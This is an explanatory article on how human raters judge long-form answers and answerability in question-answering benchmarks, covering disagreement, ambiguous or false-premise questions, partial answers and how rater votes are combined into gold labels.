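# Human Evaluation of Long-Form Answers: Rater Disagreement, Unanswerable Questions and Reference Answers

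## What raters are asked to judge in a long answer

Long-form question answering is the task of answering a question in connected prose, from a few sentences to a full report, rather than with a name or a date. Chatbots do it, and so do "deep research" systems, which search for documents, read them and write a report with citations. The reply is a long-form answer, whether a person or a system wrote it. Researchers pay raters, whom many papers call annotators, to judge how good these answers are. Raters also do much of their work before any system has answered a question. They decide which questions have an answer in a given text, and they write reference answers, which a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing systems) stores as the standard for scoring other answers.

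Raters always see a question and one or more answers. Usually they also see a passage, which is a text supplied with the question, often a paragraph of Wikipedia. The answer should come from this passage. Sometimes raters are given a reference answer to compare the answers with.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, left the passage out. They hired specialists in seven fields, showed them questions from Reddit forums with two answers each, and asked which answer was better, whether the choice had been hard, and why. The specialists spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. Judging took longer in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* by Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), where raters read three reports on one research question and awarded them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set of three took 45 to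 50 minutes on average.

A preference of this kind is easy to record, but it is hard to interpret without the rater's reasons. In the study by Xu and colleagues, one expert compared two explanations of why people go bald on top of the head but keep their hair at the sides. The expert chose the answer that gave both a hormonal and an environmental cause, and objected that the other gave only one theory, which might not be accurate. These objections concern both coverage and truth, which the vote alone doesn't show. The expert also noted that both answers left out genetics, so even the preferred one was incomplete.

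### Four judgements in one verdict

At least four judgements can go into a verdict like that one.

A question is answerable, given a passage, if the passage contains enough information to answer it. Answerability depends only on the question and the passage, so a rater can try to judge it before any answer exists. If the rater decides that the passage does not contain enough, the benchmark stores a no-answer label, and the correct reply from a system is an abstention, which is a statement that it cannot answer all or part of the question.

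A claim in the answer is supported when a text gives sufficient evidence for it. Faithfulness and groundedness are common names for much the same thing. Judging support requires close reading but little outside knowledge. Outside knowledge can even make the judgment less reliable, because a rater who already believes a claim may not notice that the text doesn't address it.

Whether an answer is true doesn't depend on what is in the passage, so the rater must know the subject or have time to look it up.

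Raters also judge whether the answer addresses what the asker wanted to know, covers enough of it, and is clear enough for the asker to follow. Raters seldom meet the asker, so they infer the need from one line of text, and two sensible people can infer different needs.

In practice, an answer can pass one of these judgements and fail another. *CLAPNQ* (Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 4,946 questions, each paired with a Wikipedia passage, with reference answers that are typically two or three sentences long. Its preprint (Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about who played Scotty in the new Star Trek film, paired with a passage about the childhood of a different actor from the film. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, replied that Simon Pegg played Scotty, which is true but not supported by the passage.

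Human ratings by Rosenthal and colleagues show the same split on a larger scale. Three raters scored answers to 40 answerable questions from 1 to 4, once for faithfulness to the text and once for appropriateness. They were told not to use the passage for the second score. In the test where systems worked from three retrieved passages, a small model that Rosenthal and colleagues had trained on their own data averaged 3.8 for faithfulness and 3.2 for appropriateness, while GPT-3.5 averaged 3.0 and 3.6. Both models are now dated, but the result still matters because which one ranked higher depended on what the raters were judging.

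Even this form did not separate every quality. "Appropriate" covered whether an answer looked useful, concise and complete, and the main text of the paper adds whether it looked correct. That may be why the raters agreed less about appropriateness (68%) than about faithfulness (91%). Faithfulness also included some judgment of completeness. Given a passage on the history of printing, GPT-3.5 credited Johannes Gutenberg with the press, and Rosenthal and colleagues call the answer only partly faithful because it leaves out the earlier Chinese invention, which is also in the passage. Counting omissions against faithfulness makes that score harder to interpret.

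Hwang and colleagues went further in a second task, in which raters ticked the irrelevant passages in each report, rated on a five-point scale how far it covered what they had expected, and checked five to eight central claims against the cited sources. Each system finds its own documents in this task, so raters judge support by comparing a claim with the source it cites rather than with a supplied passage. Relevance and coverage are both parts of serving the asker. The form has no item on whether claims are true, so a claim that accurately repeats a mistake in its source would pass the citation check.

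### One item, three defensible verdicts

Rosenthal and colleagues introduce their benchmark with a question someone typed into Google, "what is the story of call of duty zombie". The passage paired with it comes from the Wikipedia article on *Call of Duty: Black Ops III*, a shooting game from 2015. It includes the setting (2065, amid climate change and new technologies), a sentence on the story, which follows a group of black ops soldiers, and two sentences on cooperative play and the player's cybernetic abilities. Zombies appear only in the last sentence, which mentions a separate Zombies mode and a "Nightmares" mode with zombies as the enemies.

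The benchmark labels the question as answerable. The reference answer combines two details from the passage, the 2065 setting and the existence of the two modes.

Several annotators had to accept this example. The first picked the paragraph out of the Wikipedia article as one that answers the question. The second marked the relevant sentences and wrote an answer from them. Because those sentences were not next to each other in the passage, the answer went to another annotator, who could keep it, change it or skip the question. Rosenthal and colleagues present the result as a plain illustration and report no dispute over it, though it is easy to imagine three careful raters disagreeing about it.

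One rater accepts the reference answer. This rater reads "call of duty zombie" as a loose name for a Call of Duty game with zombies in it, and thinks the asker wants to know roughly what the game is about. The reference answer says when the game is set, what its world is, and how the zombies fit in. The passage supports each part of the answer, and the answer is short.

Another rater calls the reference incomplete, and can cite the benchmark's own standard that a response must contain all the information needed to answer the question. The reference omits the one sentence in the passage about whose story this is. Adding the soldiers would take a few words. But the rater may have a more basic objection, that the reference describes a setting where nothing happens, which is not a story. Rewriting the reference can't fix that, because the passage has no events in it either. A single tick for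 "incomplete" therefore doesn't show whether the rater is criticizing the person who wrote the reference or the passage they had to write it from.

The last rater chooses "no answer" because the passage contains neither of the zombie plots. Call of Duty Zombies is a game mode that has run through the series since 2008, with its own storyline. In *Black Ops III*, that storyline opens in a fictional city in 1944, where monsters from another dimension manipulate four people into releasing an ancient beast. It is unrelated to the soldiers of 2065. Nightmares also has a separate plot, about a virus that raises the dead. This rater considers the reference misleading as well as incomplete, because it mentions the year 2065 directly before the Zombies mode, and a reader who asked about zombies will naturally assume the date applies to them.

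All three could agree that the passage supports the reference, since both sentences of the reference appear there almost word for word. But the reference is probably wrong on a small point. In the passage, zombies replace all the enemies in Nightmares, while in fuller accounts of the game they replace most. How useful the reference is depends on who asked. It gives some help to a parent wondering what sort of game this is, but none to a player who wanted the plot of Zombies.

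The raters mainly disagree about whether the question is answerable, because they differ on what "call of duty zombie" refers to and how much of a story is enough. Closer reading of the passage would settle neither point. An item is contested if careful raters still label it differently. Benchmarks generally still keep one gold label per item, which is treated as correct. This label usually comes from combining several raters' labels or from adjudication, in which the raters talk it through or a further rater decides. Adjudication would give the zombie question a single label but would not establish what the person who asked it meant.

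On the form that Rosenthal and colleagues reproduce, annotators could mark a question and its answer as "Complete Answer" or "Partial Answer", or skip the question as having no answer. But the paper's list of released data fields includes only the selected sentences, the annotation round and whether the chosen text was contiguous, not the mark for a partial answer. A user of the benchmark who sees only "answerable" and a reference cannot tell whether the reference is a full answer or just the best that somebody could do with the paragraph.

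### Where the questions come from

The mismatch between question and passage is no freak. It follows from the way in which the question entered the benchmark.

CLAPNQ draws its questions from *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019), a larger collection of Google queries. Each query had at least eight words, had been typed by several users within a short period, and returned a Wikipedia page among the top five results. The asker did not choose the page. Before seeing any article, annotators rejected queries that were ambiguous or incomprehensible, asked for an opinion, or contained a clear false presupposition. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) gives the example of a query about which Harry Potter film came out in 2008, when none did. About 14% of queries failed this first check. The zombie question must have passed, so at least one annotator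 found it clear enough. That is understandable, because the ambiguity shows only when a reader knows that Zombies is a mode with its own plot, or tries to fit the query to a page about something else.

Questions can also come from forum posts. Xu and colleagues used two Reddit forums, one for simple explanations and one for history, where askers often write a whole paragraph. This helps raters understand what the asker needs. But the posts usually come without a passage, and the human answers used for comparison come from whoever chose to reply.

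In a third kind of benchmark, people write questions about a passage they have just read. The best-known example is SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia paragraphs. Its later version, SQuAD 2.0, includes questions that workers deliberately made unanswerable, for instance by changing a name.

Experts also write or select questions in their own fields, and researchers can ask an expert who wrote a question what it meant. Recent benchmarks for research reports rely heavily on experts. Of the twelve that Hwang and colleagues compare, six use questions, topics or tasks that experts wrote or curated, three use synthetic ones, only two take queries from real users, and one starts from the abstracts of papers.

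Questions written without sight of the passage are harder to settle. A writer who has just read a paragraph borrows its words and asks about something in it, or something deliberately missing from it. Someone typing a search query hasn't seen the page, so the query may share few words with the page that holds the answer, or several with a page that doesn't. Asai and Choi found a model naming Billy Joel as the singer of "Angel of My Life" because the page paired with the question was about his song "My Life". The zombie item could mislead in the same way, because "story" and "zombies" both occur in the passage, several sentences apart, but the story is not about the zombies. Search queries are also often vague, and a page may answer them only in part. SQuAD's writers had no reason to create such cases.

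Asai and Choi put numbers on the difference. They had models of the period sort questions into answerable and unanswerable, first from the question alone and then with the text:

| Questions | Question alone | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, written from the passage | 63.0% correct | 94.1% correct |
| Natural Questions, from Google | 72.7% correct | 82.5% correct |

Seeing the paragraph was nearly enough to determine whether a SQuAD 2.0 question was answerable, but it helped much less for the Google queries in Natural Questions. Length explains part of the gap, since a SQuAD question comes with one paragraph and a Natural Questions page averages about 131. It cannot explain all of it, because the gold labels for the Google queries depend on human judgements, and any two annotators agreed on answerability only 78.9% of the time. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues studied their raters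 more closely, they needed a separate category for answers that are correct but debatable.

People who build and use these benchmarks make the judgements in roughly the same order. They first record whether each question is answerable, and then someone writes a reference answer for each answerable question. Next they choose raters, design the form, measure how far the raters agree, and try to remove the disagreement that clearer instructions can resolve. They score the systems last. A judge model, a language model that grades answers in place of a human rater, now often does the scoring, and researchers check its grades against those of human raters, who may disagree with each other.

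## Deciding whether a passage answers the question

Careless reading causes some disagreements over whether a passage answers a question. But when Kwiatkowski and colleagues collected 25 people's labels for the same items while building Natural Questions, most of the disagreements were on questions that could reasonably be judged either way.

### Twenty-five labels for one question

Usually, one rater spent about 80 seconds on each query. If the question passed the first check, the rater looked for the earliest paragraph, table or list with enough information for a reader to infer the complete answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues call this passage the "long answer", although the rater selects it rather than writes it. The rater then marked a short answer within it, such as a name, if there was one. If no single passage was sufficient, the rater chose "no answer", even when the information was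 scattered across the page. Raters marked a long answer for 49% of the queries.

To check these choices, the team drew 139 items for which a rater had marked a long answer. The four experts who had written the guidelines read each question beside the marked text, judged it separately, and then met to agree on one verdict per item. "Correct" meant the answer was right beyond a reasonable doubt. "Correct but debatable" meant a reasonable person could be satisfied with the answer but could also doubt it. "Wrong" meant there was no convincing evidence for the answer. The experts called 59% of the long answers correct, 31% debatable and 10% wrong. Short answers did a little worse, at 51%, 33% and 16%.

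Kwiatkowski and colleagues report that 90% of the long answers are right, but this figure includes debatable answers. Counting those as wrong would lower it to 59%. They defend including debatable answers by arguing that such an answer would still be very useful to someone searching. They also say that a rater would be justified in either marking it or leaving it unmarked.

Another 24 raters then labelled each of the 139 items, and the team calculated what share of the 25 had found any long answer on the page. Where more than 80% had found one, the experts had overwhelmingly judged the original answer correct. Where fewer than 20% had, it tended to be wrong. Between those levels, most of the disagreement came from answers the experts had classed as debatable. Because the experts judged the answers in a separate exercise, this is good evidence that a split vote reflects something about the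 item. On one question, 13 raters found an answer on the page and 12 did not, and only four of the 13 chose the same passage.

A minority of raters can also be right. At least 40% of the raters found an answer for 122 of the items, and the experts accepted 114 of those answers as correct or debatable. For the other 17 items, Kwiatkowski and colleagues report the share of wrong answers both as "over 35%" and as 11 of 17, which would be 65%. Only the lower figure, six items, fits their total of 10% wrong. If six is correct, the experts accepted 11 answers that most raters had not found or had not thought good enough. Seventeen items is a small sample, but the result is a reason to be wary of deciding by simple majority. When scoring systems, the team requires an answer if at least two of five raters found one.

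Raters can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a passage answers the question. For the query "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle", 14 of the 25 raters marked all or part of "to the lungs" as the short answer. Six wanted something more precise, such as a phrase naming the valve and the pulmonary arteries, and five decided that there was no adequate short answer. They could have disagreed without any of them misunderstanding the heart, because the detail needed depends on who is asking. "The lungs" is enough for a child doing homework, but a nursing student may need the arteries, and raters can't tell from the query who typed it. The five who found no adequate short answer may still have thought that some paragraph answered the question.

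The study sampled only items for which a rater had already found an answer, so its 139 items show how doubtful such answers are. They can't show how often raters are wrong to choose "no answer", the label on the other 51% of the queries.

### What lies behind a no-answer label

Asai and Choi took 450 English items from Natural Questions for which every rater had agreed there was no answer. They searched the web for answers themselves, then sorted the items by why the raters had found none. The table gives their six causes, each with one of their examples.

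| Cause | Example query | Wikipedia page supplied | Share of 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid question, whose intent a reader can only guess | "the judds love can build a bridge album" | *Love Can Build a Bridge* | 38% |
| Factual question, answer not on the page | the DVD release date of the second season of *This Is Us* | Article on that season | 25% |
| Question needing a longer explanation than any one paragraph gives | how a Bernese mountain dog differs from a Swiss one | Bernese Mountain Dog | 20% |
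| Answer on the page, but raters missed it | "who played will smith's girlfriend in independence day" | *Independence Day* | 8% |
| Evidence spread over several paragraphs or articles | "how many states in india have at least one international border" | Border | 6% |
| False presupposition | "what harry potter movie came out in 2008" | *Harry Potter* film series | 3% |

In 41% of these items, the question was invalid or assumed something false, so a developer who takes "no answer" to describe the page will misunderstand them. Another 26% needed a longer explanation or several pieces of evidence. Some of these are unanswerable partly because the task requires the answer to be in a single paragraph.

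The 8% figure for missed answers partly fills the gap left by the 25-label study. On these items, every rater had said "no answer" and overlooked an answer on the page, so a no-answer label can be wrong even when all raters agree. Asai and Choi found such mistakes more often where raters had to skim long documents. The figure doesn't cover items on which, say, one rater in five had found an answer, because those weren't in the sample.

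The shares also depend heavily on where the questions come from. Asai and Choi had native speakers sort another 350 items from TyDi QA, a collection of questions that speakers of eleven languages wrote. In the five languages they studied, invalid questions made up only 2% to 14% of the unanswerable items. The main cause was a factual question whose answer was not in the text supplied, which accounted for between 50% of the items (in Russian) and 74% (in Telugu). Of the Russian questions, 32% needed evidence from several places. Missed answers ranged from 1% in Korean to 18% in Bengali, though the Bengali sample had only 50 items.

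For two thirds of the Japanese factual misses, the annotators found the answer on a different Wikipedia page. For 10 of the 23 Russian ones, the answer was on the page supplied, but in a table or information box that TyDi QA had removed. Those raters were right about the text they saw, but a reader of the live page would have disagreed. Nobody could find an answer to a few questions, such as who the father of the Bangladeshi scientist Abdus Sattar Khan was.

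Classifying why a question has no answer also took judgement. On the first English examples, Asai and Choi's annotators agreed about 70% of the time. After they discussed the common confusions, agreement on new samples rose above 90%, so explicit rules can settle many disputes of this kind. The improvement is weaker evidence that rules can settle disputes about whether a passage answers a question, because the original raters had already agreed on every item.

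### Questions with several readings

Many ambiguous queries got past the first check in Natural Questions. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) took 14,042 answered questions from Natural Questions and asked workers to find every plausible answer on Wikipedia. For each answer, the worker also rewrote the question with as few changes as possible, so that only that answer fitted. More than half of the development and test questions had at least two answers.

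One seemingly clear question is when the film *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out, but the Wikipedia article gives both a London premiere on 4 November 2001 and a cinema release on 16 November. In a sample of 100 items, 39% had an unclear event of this sort, and 23% had a name that fitted more than one person or thing. For example, a question about how many sacks Clay Matthews has in his American football career has two answers, because a father and son share the name. Other questions left open which property to count (27%), what type of answer to give (16%) or which date the asker had in mind (13%). Some items had more than one of these problems.

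People think of different readings of the same question. Min and colleagues compared the answers of two workers who had searched independently, using F1, a score that reaches 100 when two lists match exactly. The workers' answers scored 60.8 against each other. When the researchers checked 50 questions that a further worker had reviewed, their answers scored 89.0 against the reviewer's. The most likely explanation is that people overlook readings that they would accept if someone pointed them out. The training data fits this explanation, since only one worker searched for each question and 47% of the questions had several answers, a lower share than in the sets with two workers and a reviewer.

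*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. "Surface-detectable" ambiguity is visible in the question itself, and a system can do little but ask for more detail. "Knowledge-dependent" ambiguity has definite interpretations, but a reader has to know about them to choose between them. A check made before the page appears can catch "Who won?" but will seldom catch a question that could be about either of the two Clay Matthewses.

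A high agreement rate on ambiguity can also be misleading. Five graduate raters checked a sample of 60 items for *MARCH* (2025), a benchmark of ambiguous questions that require several steps of reasoning. Their verdicts on ambiguity matched 97.8% of the time, but their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.59, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This can happen when nearly all items get the same label, because raters will then usually match even if they can't tell ambiguous questions from clear ones.

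*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most explicit rules for how a rater should judge a passage when the question has two readings. It defines a passage as sufficient if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the passage. "Plausible" means of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The answer may be false, so the rater doesn't need to know the correct one.

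If a question is ambiguous, the passage must distinguish the possible meanings and answer the question for each. Joren and colleagues give the example "What sport does Mia play?" with a passage saying that Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball. They call the passage sufficient because it gives the answer whichever Mia the asker means. The sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. A passage that also says Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille is sufficient.

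These rules would have helped with some of the cases above, but they work only for a rater who has noticed the ambiguity. Suppose the passage is about the younger Clay Matthews and never mentions his father. Two raters can both follow the rules and still disagree. A rater who has heard of only one player finds a plausible answer and marks the passage sufficient, while a rater who knows of both sees that the passage doesn't distinguish between them and marks it insufficient. Raters can also disagree on the "call of duty zombie" question from CLAPNQ, depending on how well they know the games.

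### Questions that assume something false

Someone on a Reddit forum for simple explanations asked how any action can happen if every action has an equal and opposite reaction to balance it out. The question wrongly presupposes that both forces act on the same object. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) labelled about 8,400 questions from this forum and found a false presupposition in 25% of them. By the same definition, the share in Natural Questions was under 5%, probably because its raters had thrown out the clear cases.

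Yu and colleagues object to calling a question unanswerable because it is based on a mistake. The best reply corrects the mistake, and a passage on Newton's third law, for example, can contain everything needed to do that. Two raters can agree on every fact and still choose opposite labels, one because the passage tells the asker what they need to know and the other because the question, as asked, has no answer.

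Raters also have to decide whether the asker made the assumption at all. Another forum user asked how executives can sit on the boards of several large companies. The top comment replied that boards meet only occasionally and leave daily business to the chief executive. The asker may have believed that boards run companies day to day, or may just have wondered how busy people find the time. Yu and colleagues list this as a case they could not settle. Counting rules also make a large difference. They report that another team working on the same forum found false presuppositions in only 10% of questions, because it left out answers that rejected the assumption in part.

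To measure how hard the task is, Yu and colleagues asked two people to label 186 questions with the most popular comment in view, and 186 without it but with the web to search. They scored 85.1 with the comment and 70.9 without it, on a scale of 100 that weights both labels equally. The researchers then examined 44 of the errors made without the comment. Fifteen came from ambiguity, either in the language or in whether the asker had made the assumption, ten from websites that contradicted each other, and four from differing views on whether the false assumption was important enough to correct. Another five were labelling slips, in five the person had failed to find the evidence, and in five the benchmark's own label was wrong.

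Raters also have trouble distinguishing correcting from abstaining when they label the replies of AI systems. For *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of when systems decline to answer, three annotators labelled 70 replies, and their average pairwise kappa was 0.57. It rose to 0.67 when the researchers merged abstentions with replies that denied the question's premise. This suggests that annotators often confused the two labels, but with so few replies the margins of error overlap widely.

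### Partial answers and missing steps

A passage rarely states the answer in the question's own words, so the reader has to connect the two. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *BoolQ*, collected 16,000 yes/no queries from Google, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that a rater had marked as containing the answer. Recognising a paraphrase was enough for only 38.7% of the questions they analysed. The others required more, such as accepting an example as proof or using world knowledge.

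Some of these steps are open to dispute. The stored answer to whether a hurricane has ever hit the UK is yes, based on a paragraph that describes the Great Storm of 1987 as a "violent extratropical cyclone". That is fair in everyday speech, but a meteorologist, who uses "hurricane" only for certain tropical storms, would object that the paragraph gives no example of one. When three members of the team relabelled 110 questions and settled their differences by discussion, their answers differed from the originals in 11 cases. They attributed five to misreading and considered the other six ambiguous or debatable.

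Sara Rosenthal, who later led the work on CLAPNQ, tried with Bornea and colleagues (2021) to record such doubts instead of resolving them. In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?*, they gave annotators about 3,000 yes/no questions from BoolQ and the English part of TyDi QA, with the original answers hidden. The annotators marked the sentences that supported "yes" or "no", and could call the evidence weak and give a reason. At least one annotator called the evidence weak for 28% of the marked sentences from BoolQ and 38% of those from TyDi QA.

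The question "Can the Queen dissolve parliament?" was paired with a passage that gives only weak evidence. According to the passage, Parliament dissolved automatically for the first time in 2015, "as opposed to being dissolved by Royal Proclamation". A reader can infer that the Queen used to dissolve it, but not whether she still could, since the passage also mentions a recent law on fixed terms. Another question was whether the actors really sing in *Grey's Anatomy*. The passage mentions a vocal coach and four days of recording vocals, but doesn't explicitly state that the voices in the programme are the actors' own. The annotators called this a partial answer, which they could not have done if the form had only offered a choice between a full answer and no answer.

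Joren and colleagues let the reader combine facts, but the passage must supply the connection between them. A passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't show where Bob was born, unless it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Natural Questions raters, by contrast, had to choose "no answer" when no single paragraph, table or list was enough, even if several together were. The same page can therefore be labelled unanswerable in one benchmark and sufficient in another without any rater making a mistake.

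Long chains are still hard to judge. MuSiQue is a benchmark of questions made by linking two to four simpler ones, with 20 text snippets supplied for each. Joren and colleagues ran an automatic classifier, built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 500 questions that MuSiQue's makers had labelled answerable. It classified the snippets as insufficient for 55.4% of them. The classifier had matched human labels on 93% of a separate set of 115 items, so its errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, long chains may have been harder for it than those items.

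### When the passage does not mention it

For a yes/no question, if a passage doesn't mention something, a rater can take the omission as a "no" or as a lack of evidence.

Clark and colleagues sometimes treat a passage's omission of a fact as an answer. One question is whether the daughter of the speed skater Bonnie Blair made the Olympic team. The passage mentions that the daughter competed at the 2018 US Olympic trials but not whether she made the team. The stored answer is no, because a passage listing her skating achievements would surely have included a place in the team. About 6.6% of the questions they analysed relied on this kind of reasoning.

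Rosenthal and colleagues' annotators found no answer for 13% of the BoolQ questions and 9% of the TyDi QA questions, in data that was supposed to contain only answerable questions. One BoolQ question was about whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia. The document covered the games but didn't mention Australia, so the annotators marked the question unanswerable, although someone had earlier taken the same material as an answer. Some of the other unanswerable questions came with the wrong page, such as one about whether a Major General Douglas was dead, which was paired with an article on Douglas Haig.

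The two decisions are compatible. An omission counts as evidence only if the writer would normally have included the missing fact. A biography that follows a young skater as far as the Olympic trials would also mention the Olympics if the skater had competed there, but a general article on game cartridges has little reason to list every country where they work. Raters need some knowledge of what such texts usually cover to apply this test, so they will still disagree on borderline cases.

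Sometimes a document answers a question by not covering a topic. In *Conversations with Documents*, ter Hoeve, Sim and colleagues (2020) asked people who had read only the introduction to a work document what they would want to know about it. Many asked whether the document covered some topic. When the correct answer is no, there is nothing to highlight as evidence, so the form had a box for answers without evidence. Workers ticked it for a quarter of their answers to yes/no questions.

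Even so, the three workers who read each full document often disagreed about whether it could answer the question, and were unanimous for only 52% of questions. Ter Hoeve and colleagues compare this with the 25% expected if each worker tossed a coin. Since 40% of labels were "no answer", workers labelling at random in that proportion would be unanimous about 28% of the time.

Sometimes a passage supports both "yes" and "no". For the question of whether a chess player must say "check", the passage describes doing so as customary in informal games but rare in formal competitions. When all the annotators labelled the same 127 questions from TyDi QA, different annotators marked conflicting "yes" and "no" sentences for 27% of the questions. Joren and colleagues' rules suggest how to deal with these cases. The chess passage is sufficient for a full reply because, like the passage about the two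 Mias, it gives the condition under which each answer holds. A passage that contradicts itself and gives no way to tell which statement applies is insufficient.

### Grading answerability

A third label between "answerable" and "unanswerable" seems the obvious way to handle partial answers, at least. How well it works depends on whether raters can count the parts of an answer.

In *Assessing the Answerability of Queries in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) used three labels for programmers' requests. Each request was paired with descriptions of three software functions, and it was partially answerable if the descriptions covered only some of what the programmer asked for. The researchers created many of these cases deliberately, for example by joining a request that had a solution to one that did not. Four programming experts labelled the items and discussed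 any they disagreed on. When two further experts labelled the data independently, the kappa across the three sets of labels was 0.74, which is high for judgements of this kind.

Decker, Amblard and Breitholtz (2026), in *Do we need to answer that question?*, had a language model generate 7,124 questions that might occur to someone partway through a recorded conversation. Two sets of annotators then judged whether the rest of the conversation answered each question fully, partly or not at all. They gave the same label 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. They agreed most on questions that received no answer, and had more trouble separating partial from full answers. A version of kappa that penalises disagreements between neighbouring labels less gave values between 0.62 and 0.68.

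Conversations differ from encyclopedia passages, but the difficulty is probably similar. In Kim and colleagues' data, "partly" means one request out of two. Questions about the story of a video game or the causes of a war have no such count, so raters must decide how much is enough. Some of the disagreement then moves to the boundary between "partly" and "fully". The middle label is still useful, because when raters split between "partly" and "fully", a developer can tell that the passage is of some use, which a split between "answer" and "no answer" doesn't show. Joren and colleagues used a two-way label and proposed a graded score as future work.

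### Question first, passage second

Raters should decide what the question means before they look for the answer. Otherwise they may unconsciously reinterpret the question to fit the passage. But Min and colleagues' results show that some interpretations become apparent only from reading the text, so raters should also be allowed to revise their interpretation. The following steps combine rules from several of these studies.

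1. Read the question without the passage. If you cannot tell what information the asker wants, record "unclear question" and stop. Do not record "no answer".
2. Write down each reading you can think of and what a complete answer to it would contain. Note anything the question takes for granted.
3. Read the passage. If it reveals another reading, add that reading to the list.
4. If the passage shows that the question assumes something false, mark the sentence that corrects it and record a false presupposition.
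5. For each remaining reading, mark the evidence and record whether it answers the question fully, partly or not at all. Combine facts from different paragraphs if the passage connects them, and note any step that needs outside knowledge.
6. If the question is a yes/no question and the passage never mentions the point, record "no" only if a text of this kind would normally have mentioned it. Otherwise record that the passage does not answer.

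For "what is the story of call of duty zombie", a rater who knows the games would write down two readings at the second step. If the asker means the game as a whole, the passage partly answers the question, because it gives the setting and main characters but no events. If the asker means the Zombies mode, the passage doesn't answer it at all. A rater who has never heard of the mode may list only the first reading, since the passage mentions the mode but not its plot, which may not be enough to suggest the second. If so, the two raters would still disagree, but a third person could see from their notes that a missing reading was the cause and check it in a minute.

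## Recording and scoring "no answer"

Most benchmarks don't store notes like these. Their makers combine the raters' votes into one label, and for a contested question that label depends on how they count the votes and which raters happened to vote.

### From five votes to one label

Kwiatkowski and colleagues collected labels from five raters for each Natural Questions item used to test systems. If at least two raters found an answer on the page, a system must return a passage that at least one of them chose. Otherwise, the only correct output is "no answer".

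Suppose that 40% of all possible raters would find an answer to a question, and that five raters drawn at random judge it independently. There is an 8% chance (0.6⁵) that none of them finds an answer and a 26% chance (5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴) that exactly one does. If two raters are enough to make the question count as answerable, the chance that it does is therefore 66%. The chance is 32% under a majority rule, which requires three raters, and 40% with a single rater. The table gives the results for other questions.

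| Raters who would find an answer | At least two of five do | At least three of five do | None of five does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1% | 59% |
| 20% | 26% | 6% | 33% |
| 40% | 66% | 32% | 8% |
| 60% | 91% | 68% | 1% |
| 80% | 99% | 94% | under 0.1% |

If two separate panels of five judged the 40% question under the two-of-five rule, they would give it different labels 45% of the time. A user who sees only the stored label cannot tell such a question from one on which all five raters agreed.

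The rule also determines when a system can expect a higher score by answering. Let *p* be the share of raters who would find an answer, and assume they would all choose the same passage. "No answer" is correct when none or one of the five raters finds it, which has probability (1 − *p*)⁵ + 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴. This equals one half when *p* is about 0.314. A developer who wants the highest score should therefore make the system answer whenever more than 31% of raters would find an answer, even if two thirds would say the page has none.

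The break-even point rises if raters would choose different passages, because the system may then pick the wrong one. Answering is often still the better choice. On the question that 13 of 25 raters could answer, only four chose the same passage. If those proportions held for raters in general, a system giving that passage would be marked correct 54% of the time, and one saying "no answer" 16% of the time. Such a low threshold suits a search engine, where a doubtful passage wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, but it would be a poor choice for questions about drug doses.

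To estimate the best score a system could reach, Kwiatkowski and colleagues set aside five of the 25 labels for each question as the standard and combined the other 20 into one "super-annotator". It answered if at least eight of the 20 found an answer, and gave the passage that most of them chose. Its answers were correct 90.0% of the time (precision), and it correctly answered 84.6% of the questions that needed an answer (recall). Its F1, which combines the two figures, was 87.2. A single rater had a precision of 80.4%, a recall of 67.6% and an F1 of 73.4.

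The 20 people did better than the one because 20 labels show roughly how raters in general would vote, while a single label is one random draw, not because they were better at reading. On the question that 40% of raters can answer, a single rater matches the verdict of a five-person panel only 47% of the time, while always answering matches it 66% of the time. On a question that 80% can answer, the figures are 80% and 99%. Pooling labels also helps in choosing the passage, since a single rater may pick an unusual one. The difference is largest in recall because the two-of-five rule counts many questions as answerable that a single rater would often leave unanswered.

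A system can therefore beat a single human rater by predicting the vote. One had done so by January 2021, when Asai and Choi reported an F1 of 75.8 for a model called ETC. Its score rose to 84.6 when they specified which questions had answers, so most of the gap between ETC and the pooled raters came from deciding whether to answer rather than from finding the right passage.

### How no-answer items are made

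Rosenthal and colleagues took the no-answer questions in CLAPNQ from Natural Questions. For the 1,791 training items, they relied on one rater's judgement that the page had no answer. For the 600 items in the development and test sets, all five raters had to agree. A question that 40% of raters could answer had a 60% chance of qualifying for the training set but only an 8% chance of qualifying for the development or test set. Requiring all five raters to agree keeps doubtful labels out of those two sets, but it also leaves them with few contested questions.

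Requiring raters to be unanimous can remove a large part of a collection. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced *SelfAware*, a benchmark that mixes 2,337 answerable questions with unanswerable ones. To find the unanswerable ones, three analysts independently judged 2,858 candidates from sites such as Quora, and the researchers kept only the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable.

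CLAPNQ also needed a passage for each no-answer question, but the Natural Questions raters had not marked one, so Rosenthal and colleagues picked a passage at random from the same Wikipedia page. The no-answer label is still likely to be right, because if nothing on the page answers the question, the chosen passage doesn't either. Even if the raters missed an answer, a random passage from a long page will seldom contain it. But the passage may have so little to do with the question that abstaining is easy.

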